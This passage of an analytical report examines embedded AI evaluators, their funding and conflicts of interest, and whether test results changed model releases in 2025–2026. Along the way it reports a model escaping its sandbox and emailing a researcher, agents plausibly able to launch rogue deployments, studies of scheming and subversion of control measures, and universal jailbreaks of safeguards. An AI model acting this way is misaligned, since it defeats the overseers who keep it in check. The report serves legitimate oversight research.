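The dismissals affect evaluation whichever side is right about them. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and Korbak and colleagues warned that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak. The group asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to narrow what outside auditors could see.

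### Anthropic's evaluators and OpenAI's

OpenAI did not end its work with METR. It did set much narrower limits than Anthropic had set a month earlier.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that METR staff were starting to receive employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the material would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, but that evaluators could see this material and give the public their conclusions. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment, office space and almost the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions,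 but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each working on a separate subject. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.) METR sets its own priorities within that run and can examine saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. It also has a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, on monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI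 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought its role looked a lot like contract work.

Apollo Research and the nonprofit Transluce published more of their terms. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the measures meant to align and control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

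| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | OpenAI approves each person |
| Length | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Almost that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, saved versions, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and transcripts |
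| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive findings | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto for Anthropic | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
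| How it can end | Anthropic can revoke access, according to Gyges | The pilot runs out | The pilot runs out; both sides intend a broader one in early 2027 |

Gyges raised the problem of revocation in September, before METR's team moved in, and Anthropic's published terms do not resolve it. OpenAI has less need to revoke access because its pilots expire on their own, and an evaluator hoping for a second, deeper assessment has a reason to be agreeable during the first. No law in force requires either company to keep these particular evaluators.

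Both companies fall short of the Forum's conditions, though Anthropic comes closer to meeting them. METR's access at Anthropic is close to that of a senior risk assessor, whereas Transluce wrote that its access at OpenAI was "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This gives employees the clear rule that the dismissed researchers had asked for, but an unapproved employee with concerns could not discuss them with Apollo until OpenAI knew.

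OpenAI does better on the variety of its evaluators, with four organisations working at once. Anthropic had METR working inside the company, was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, sensibly noted that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

OpenAI's publication terms are looser than those in its 2025 contracts but tighter than the Forum would allow. The phrase "other non-public information" covers nearly anything an embedded evaluator might learn. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves the same gap as the older contracts, and it is harder to defend after an incident that began before release. OpenAI partly offsets these limits. Transluce's full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board,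 and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how a redaction affects Apollo's conclusions.

Neither company has removed the threat of retaliation. Anthropic kept working with METR after a critical review, but an evaluator could not rely on that good record for protection if relations worsened.

### One part of one model's training

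Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that embedded evaluation might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Its method is to try to verify or falsify a company's safety claims one at a time. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four such claims about scheming: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have never attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

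A claim that something has never happened is easier to refute than to confirm. One genuine attempt at subversion would refute the claim that models have never attempted it, while confirming the claim requires records of all internal use. Suppose one of ten parts of training rewarded subversion. An evaluator who can examine only one part has a 10% chance of seeing the problem if the part is picked at random, but nobody can calculate the chance if the company picks it.

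In early December, a dispute broke out over how much access OpenAI would give Apollo for its assessment. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen of OpenAI called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended, and said it was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo, saying in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims OpenAI had assigned to Apollo.

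Chen's word "initial" suggests that access could grow, and starting small would be a reasonable way to run a pilot. OpenAI had also told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. But *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that even before the dispute, Apollo had said the pilot did not meet Apollo's standards for a credible embedded evaluation. If the scope stays as Meinke described it, Apollo could find a problem, but it could not honestly conclude that there were none.

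One good effect of the argument so far is that Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work, a right it called "meta-transparency". Under the contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, an evaluator would have needed written permission to disclose the terms of its work. In 2026, Apollo used that right when it complained in public within three weeks of the announcement, before it had published any findings.

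### More scrutiny or just more auditing

Power expected scandals to produce demands for stricter auditing, and the events of 2026 follow that pattern closely. A safety test went badly wrong, and within two months the heads of the leading AI companies were promising to let in more evaluators. But reform after a failure is also what we would hope to see from people building a working check. One way to tell a working check from a ritual is to ask whether the new evaluators can see something the old ones could not, and whether that is the thing that went wrong.

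By that standard, much of the expansion is real. METR's study of OpenAI's largest training run directly examines how models behave during development, the stage at which the Hugging Face incident arose and which final tests miss. METR already published an assessment on November 5 of how much AI was speeding up model development at Anthropic. NPR reported that the assessment had raised concern in the field about how close companies were to automating that work, which a ritual meant to reassure should not do.

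Transluce's pilot fits Power's account better, because Transluce will mainly review OpenAI's own checks. That could be valuable, since a company may not notice that its tests for deception are poor. But the public would learn from a favourable review only that OpenAI has good tests, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing how OpenAI's internal-only models performed on them.

Mowshowitz welcomed the OpenAI agreements because the company made them voluntarily, but insisted that they did not meet Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right. Altman made a demanding promise in September, but in November OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling an easier one, the White House Accord, which asks only for an external auditor or evaluator. Other companies have likewise measured themselves against easier commitments on capability thresholds than the ones they first made.

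The gains are also uneven. A few organisations now see far more than ARC Evals saw in 2023, while other testers have less time with each model than they used to. If a company can say that six outside testers work in its offices, readers may not ask how many days the other testers had.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have a legal right to enter, demand records and order changes, and the bank can't remove them. METR's team at Anthropic has desks there and much of the same access, but only with Anthropic's permission.

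## Who pays the evaluators and how closely they are tied to the companies

Anthropic does not pay the salaries of the METR staff who work in its offices. Some other evaluators take money from the companies they test, and some have donors or investors who have bought shares in those companies. Friendships and job offers also tie evaluators to the companies. These ties give evaluators a reason to soften their findings, but do not show that they did so. Readers may be unable to tell whether a report was softened until somebody repeats the test.

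### Where the money comes from

| Evaluator | Who pays | What an unwelcome finding could cost it |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, plus a small EU contract | Access and free use of models |
| Apollo Research | The companies it tests, and customers for its products | The next contract, and access |
| Start-ups such as Goodfire | Investors and customers, including AI companies | Contracts, and with them the firm's value |
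| Accenture | Anthropic, directly | Evaluation work, and sales of services built on Claude |
| Researchers with grants from the Frontier Model Forum's fund | AI companies and charities, through one pool | Later grants |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Taxpayers | Voluntary access, and ministers' support |

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its donors include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI, which is itself an evaluator. METR accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier companies. It does use "significant free tokens", meaning that companies let it run their models without charge. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, but METR also uses the tokens for general research and engineering, which makes them a subsidy.

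With this income, METR could survive a quarrel with any one company, but it would have less to offer its donors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for those donors, lists as its first achievement a study that relied on "unprecedented access to models and information".

Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates. Under the rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market price and refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. It takes no grants or investments from these companies, and it does not let staff work on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

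These rules prevent a company from buying a result outright, but not from hiring a different evaluator next time. Suppose a contract is worth $2 million, and a harsh report lowers the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. The harsh report then costs the evaluator an expected $800,000 (0.4 × $2 million), even though no term of the contract depends on the result. Apollo's public complaint about OpenAI in December suggests that it will sometimes accept such a cost. Apollo also sells products for overseeing AI agents to other customers. This makes it less dependent on the developers but gives it a reason to want people to worry about agents.

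Start-ups that test or inspect models also have investors to satisfy. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, raised money from Anthropic in April 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, noted that public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, Goodfire would probably be biased towards harsh findings about OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

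Accenture has the closest commercial ties of any evaluator in the table. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic pays for the work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture agreed to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and to design products together for Accenture's clients.

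Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A damaging report might cost Accenture more than that by making clients wary of the Claude services it sells them. A month after the announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet that standard, since it would survive without Anthropic, but the standard does not cover its commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

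The Frontier Model Forum has a small version of the pooled funding that Anthropic says it wants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several charities in 2023 to set up the Forum's AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million. A researcher funded this way does not have to please any one company, but still depends on the industry as a whole.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so no company can cut off their staff's salaries. Britain's began with £100 million in 2023, and the US Congress gave CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. However, the institutes' access to unreleased models mostly depends on agreements with the companies, and governments want other things from those companies. On the day it renamed UK AISI, the British government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The agreement ties the government to a company its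 institute tests, but it is not evidence that anyone altered a test.

### Checking the case against METR

Four days after OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to embed evaluators, Gyges argued in an essay that METR could not oversee Anthropic the way a supervisor oversees a bank. Gyges credits METR with professionalism and candour, but objects that it is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can make it leave.

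Gyges put METR's staff at about 35 and thought that only a tiny fraction worked directly on evaluations. METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff, so the total is about right, but there are more technical staff than Gyges implied. The objection about scale still has force, because Anthropic employs thousands of people and six visitors cannot follow everything they do. METR can hire more people with $71 million, but Barnes has said that it has to compete for staff with the companies it assesses.

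The argument that donors tie METR to Anthropic is more complicated. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety work, and its main donors invested in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges added that METR had received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded. Gyges suspected that Coefficient Giving had always meant the money for METR, but admitted having no proof.

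METR's public list of donors includes neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so it is incomplete. METR does have ties to Karnofsky, but they are indirect, because he led a charity that funded METR's parent organisation and did not run METR. Gyges therefore overstates these ties by comparing them to those of an auditor whose executive married the client's sister.

METR's own list of donors links it more directly to Anthropic's shareholders. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the investors. METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and METR has also received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has mostly distributed Tallinn's money. Both men may since have sold their shares or given them away.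 It is also hard to say which way such donors would push METR. Tallinn has had a financial interest in Anthropic's success, but he has also long feared what companies like it are building, and he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

Coefficient Giving bars its staff from trading on inside information or in companies on a restricted list. This policy addresses the risk that employees might profit from what they learn, but it doesn't reveal what the charity's main donors own.

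In a passage Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosted some of those companies' staff. The disclosure does not show that an assessor had lived with or dated anyone at Anthropic, the examples Gyges used to explain when an accountant would have to withdraw. American rules for auditors restrict certain jobs and investments held by an auditor's partner or close relatives. They also apply a general test of whether a reasonable investor would believe the auditor capable of impartial judgement.

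METR's conflict-of-interest policy contains a similar test. Staff write down a potential conflict and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published the conflict in full. Many reasonable people would trust an assessment materially less if METR's staff had friends at the company under review. Because METR leaves that judgment to its own staff, Gyges's suggestion that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly is a good one.

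METR's published work is the best evidence for its independence. In its May review of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of the staff survey behind the argument, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It also published weaknesses that its staff had found in the monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI. Donors who hold Anthropic shares did not prevent any of this. These publications do not rule out that METR softened a finding elsewhere, but anyone who alleges that it did should be able to identify the finding.

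### Staff who change sides

An evaluator can set rules about jobs more easily than about friendships. The AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote the open letter on embedded evaluators, has twelve member organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced the people and donors that connect them with AI companies and with charities linked to effective altruism. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, had worked at OpenAI and then at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that also supports METR. Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if shareholders in BP and Shell funded the charities behind the oil industry's inspectors.

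The Forum's standard for independence, AEF-1, is about 19 pages long. METR (2025) says that its own staff helped write the standard. The checklist covers anyone employed by the company or its direct competitors while working on an evaluation, but not people who have recently left the company, finished consulting for it or received a job offer from it. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

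Bak-Coleman found real examples of these gaps. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his previous job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o, whose system card lists him as a contributor.

When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the evaluators was in talks with the company about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. It also disclosed the talks alongside the assessment, which the checklist did not require, and this allowed Bak-Coleman to report them. But disclosure only warns readers about a conflict. METR could have removed the evaluator from the project or asked for the talks to wait.

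It is not obvious which way bias would have pushed that assessment. METR published it two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. A finding that AI was greatly accelerating Anthropic's research would frighten people who worry about losing control of AI, but it might please investors. METR explained in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could state its main conclusions freely, although Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than usual, even though one of the assessors might soon have been working for Anthropic.

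### The pull towards alarm

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht worries more that evaluators will be drawn towards frightening results than that they will reassure people too readily. Journalists and social media reward stories about what a new model can do, and a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in 50%. Careful measurements of how often the behaviour occurs attract much less attention. Developers may not mind such coverage, because a model that can scheme or plan a cyberattack must also be capable, and they can choose which results to feature in their system cards.

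Evaluators may also gain from laws that require testing. Leicht argues that many evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for such laws, so the groups are in effect lobbying for those evaluators' income. His main example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft California's SB 1047 while involved with the for-profit evaluator Gray Swan. Leicht says the conflict of interest was eventually resolved, but that the bill had already lost political support because of it.

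The argument explains an incentive but does not measure its effect. METR's Frontier Risk Report offers a partial test. Its striking main finding was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. In its summary for donors, METR reported this finding but also that agents could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation. It had also placed little weight on artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour, the kind of evidence Leicht thinks evaluators have most reason to favour. An organisation that simply wanted the most frightening result would probably have handled both differently.

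A bias towards alarm need not cancel out a bias in favour of the company. An evaluator could give dramatic warnings about AI in general, which please donors and annoy no particular company, while avoiding precise criticism of the company whose models it wants to test next. Readers would then be too afraid of the technology without knowing enough about which companies were handling it badly.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

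Nobody has published an experiment on how payment affects AI evaluators, but economists have run one on pollution auditors. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required its more polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

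The economists randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. Under that system, auditors were randomly assigned to plants and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians did "backchecks", repeating a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors had reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters.

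In Gujarat, some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, where someone other than the companies they audited chose and paid them. This matters for the dispute about METR and its peers because much of it concerns whether particular people are honest.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the backchecks, or how much the pooled fee would have achieved without either. Pollution auditors also have an easier job than AI evaluators. A second team can measure a chimney's actual emissions within days, and Gujarat had enough auditors to replace one with another. AI companies have few qualified evaluators to choose from, and a low score may come from honest but weak elicitation.

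The result applies most directly to evaluators that a company chooses and pays, as Anthropic does with Accenture and as the White House Accord asks its signatories to do with their auditors. A company that wants a favorable report can hire the firm most likely to write one, without asking for anything false. The result applies less directly to METR, which companies choose but do not pay, and least to government institutes.

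### Remedies that would carry over

Companies could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue or computing power, and a body they do not control could set the fees and choose the evaluators. If it chose them at random from a list of qualified organisations, an evaluator's chance of further work would not depend on its last report. In the earlier example, the expected cost of a harsh finding would fall from $800,000 to zero. The body would have to draw separately for each speciality, since a team that can test for biological weapons may not be able to run a cyberattack exercise. Random choice would add little if only two teams in the world were qualified.

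Backchecks might carry over best. An evaluator who wants to please a company can stop improving its tools a week early and truthfully report a low score. If the company kept a copy of the tested model, a second team could rerun a random tenth of the tasks with its own tools. A large gap between the two teams' scores would not prove dishonesty, but the chance of its being published would give evaluators a reason to try harder. The checks would also catch evaluators who exaggerated the danger, which pooled fees alone would not.

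Leicht wants to separate evaluators from the movement that campaigns for evaluation. He would prefer ordinary for-profit testing firms whose customers were government institutes or civil society groups. The evidence from Gujarat supports his choice of customers, because the auditors there were private firms and improved when the plants stopped choosing them. Replacing nonprofits with businesses would not help much if the AI companies remained the customers.

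None of these changes would deal with job offers or friendships. An evaluator could bar staff from assessing a company while they are discussing a job there, and could disclose their earlier work for AI companies. A ban on assessing a former employer for four years would be harder to manage, since many people who know how to test these models learned at the companies. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use a milder rule for their treatment guidelines. Experts with a relevant tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator could likewise let a former OpenAI employee help design a test of OpenAI's model but leave the conclusions to colleagues.

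Publicly funded evaluators would not need to please donors or customers, but they would still need to please ministers. If they also had a legal right of entry, they could publish a harsh report without risking their access, which no system of fees can guarantee. The regulator in Gujarat had further powers, including the power to close a plant, so accurate readings gave owners a reason to cut their pollution. American regulators do not yet have a general power to block an AI model, so even an evaluator there with fully independent funding would have to rely on the company to act on its findings.

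## Whether evaluation results have stopped or changed a release

Since May 2025, AI companies have changed several releases after poor test results, and OpenAI has cancelled one. News reports tend to treat three kinds of test as one: dangerous-capability evaluations; alignment evaluations, which cover deception and going beyond instructions; and safeguards tests, which check whether refusals and filters hold when someone tries to get past them. In some of the best-known pauses, an accident rather than a test exposed the problem.

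| Date | Model | Kind of test, and who ran it | Who decided | What changed | Evidence that the test caused the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Dangerous capability (biology); Anthropic | Anthropic | Released with added safeguards | Strong: a weaker model released the same day did not get them |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Dangerous capability (biology); OpenAI | OpenAI | Released with added safeguards | Moderate: OpenAI had planned for such a model |
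| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Dangerous capability (cyber); Anthropic | Anthropic | Restricted to about 50 partners | Moderate: other motives would also fit |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Safeguards; UK AISI | OpenAI | Released to the public after OpenAI's own fixes | Strong for the fixes; none for any delay |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Safeguards; sources differ on whose test | US government | Suspended for 18 days, after release | Moderate: the government gave few details |
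| July–August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic models in training | None; accidents during testing | Each company | Some training paused | None: the accidents caused it |
| August–September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Dangerous capability (cyber); OpenAI | OpenAI | Delayed, then released with added safeguards | Strong, though the length of the delay is unknown |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment; OpenAI | OpenAI | Cancelled | Fairly strong, but it rests on OpenAI's account |
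| November 2026 | New Anthropic models | Safeguards; Anthropic | Anthropic | Delayed by about six weeks | Moderate: it rests on Anthropic's account |

### Protections for models that might be dangerous

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic decided to protect Claude Opus 4 more strongly than Claude Sonnet 4 because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had dangerous biological abilities. This was the first time Anthropic had used that level of protection in its safety framework. It added classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with weapons, and made the model's weights harder to steal.

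The system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet, and those using Sonnet 4 about 1.7 times as high. Anthropic released both models on the same day, under the same commercial and political pressures, but gave more protection to Opus 4, which had the more worrying results. It did not tie that decision to the 2.5 figure alone, but if evaluation were only a ritual, the results should not have made that difference. The effect on the release was modest, though, because Opus 4 still went on sale at the same time as Sonnet 4.

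OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as if it had crossed that threshold. It trained the model to refuse more requests and monitored conversations for dangerous biology. UK AISI attacked the safeguards and reported weaknesses, some of which OpenAI fixed.

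The safeguards are harder to attribute to the test result in this case. OpenAI had outlined new biology safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, so it would probably have added them to its next strong model whatever the exact scores.

Both companies acted without proof that their models were dangerous. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran that summer found no significant effect on whether novices could complete the core tasks, so the protections may have guarded against an ability the models did not have. A company evaluating its models only for appearances could have used the same uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

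That July, OpenAI also postponed for a second time the release of its first open-weight model in years. Somatirtha reported in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model* that Altman wanted more safety tests and a closer look at high-risk areas before a release that the company could not undo. OpenAI delayed the release to make time for tests, not because of a bad result, so the delay is little evidence of how the company would have responded to one.

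### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model that was unusually good at cyberattacks, and they made opposite decisions about it.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public, instead giving it to roughly 50 vetted cybersecurity partners through Project Glasswing. In internal testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, some of which human reviewers had missed for decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. In one test, an early version escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), reached the internet without permission and emailed the supervising researcher to report its success.

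Altman's explanation was less flattering. In remarks quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), he called "fear-based marketing" an effective way to justify keeping control of AI, and compared the announcement to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter. The newsletter also quoted a pseudonymous commentator, roon, who joked that Anthropic's main problem was having more demand than it could handle. If so, a shortage of computing power might have kept Mythos Preview off the market anyway.

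Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and a warning can be true even if it also helps advertise the model. A shortage of computing power would explain why Anthropic had few customers for the model, but not why it chose cybersecurity specialists over the highest bidders. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The public got the model only after the safeguards had changed, which also fits Anthropic's own explanation, although the company could have added computing power in the intervening nine weeks.

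OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month. Transformer reported that UK AISI had found the model to be the most capable in the world on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. It appeared slightly weaker than Mythos Preview on such attacks. OpenAI allowed dangerous requests only from people it had vetted and relied on the model to refuse them from ordinary users.

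UK AISI tested those safeguards too. In six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past safeguards that works on almost any request of a given kind. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. UK AISI could not verify the final version, and OpenAI released it.

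OpenAI improved GPT-5.5's safeguards because of the finding, but the evaluation did not control the release. If UK AISI had found nothing, OpenAI would have released the model to the same customers, and nobody has shown that it would have done so earlier. Blocking the jailbreaks that testers already know about is also an easier standard than withstanding another six hours of testing by the people who found the last one.

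Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. The fixes may have worked, and OpenAI could also ban suspicious accounts, but he objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. He added that nothing would have stopped Anthropic from doing the same. He also said a leak involving Mythos that week suggested that Anthropic's security was not good enough for a model it considered so dangerous.

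The two models had similar abilities, so their test scores alone cannot explain why one was released to 50 organisations and the other to everybody. The companies differed in how much they trusted their safeguards, and no outside body had the authority to decide whose judgement was better.

### Whether anyone outside a company has blocked a release

No outside evaluator is publicly known to have blocked a release. UK AISI could not make OpenAI wait for a second round of tests on GPT-5.5. METR, Apollo and the other private evaluators work by agreement with the companies, and none can veto a release.

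The US government has come closest to stopping a release. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign-born employees (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for all customers.

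Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around the safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm described the order as the first known use of export controls in this way. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had reviewed the technique and found that it exposed only minor, already known flaws.

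Accounts differ on who had alarmed the government. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed to a post by Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team. Davies wrote that the team had got Fable 5 to answer single malicious questions within a few hours, and that after two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. SiliconANGLE dated the post to June 9, the day of the release. If that date is right, the institute had jailbroken the model before its release. The same article cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Commerce Department was reacting to a jailbreak reported by Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic.

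The department relaxed the order in stages. In a letter dated June 26, it said talks between the two sides had made "significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

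So an outside test of Fable 5's safeguards probably did lead to the model's removal from the market, within days and at a high cost to Anthropic. But the government acted after the release and published no standard that the model had failed. Anthropic was also already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. No one can prove that the order was part of that dispute, but the government has not published enough to rule it out.

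The US government only asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The request might have changed the release as much as an order would, because OpenAI had just watched its rival lose its two best models and would have had good reason to agree.

The government's routine reviews were voluntary and could take up to 30 days before a developer offered its model to other trusted partners. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group wary of such reviews, noted that the government had cut the period from 90 days and had earlier considered an approval system like the one for medicines. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that companies that saw the detailed framework in August still did not know how long a review would take or who would examine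 the models.

Governments have blocked AI products for reasons other than dangerous capabilities. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about a month over privacy concerns. It could do so because it had a privacy law and the power to enforce it. No government has had an equivalent law on dangerous capabilities for long enough to use it.

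### An accident, then a test result

OpenAI slowed down twice in the summer of 2026, for reasons that overlapped in time. The first slowdown came after the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release while it strengthened the computer systems it trained them on. A source told Axios that the incident had started a broader change in how the companies thought about safety (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The incident happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI paused because of the incident itself and not because of a score.

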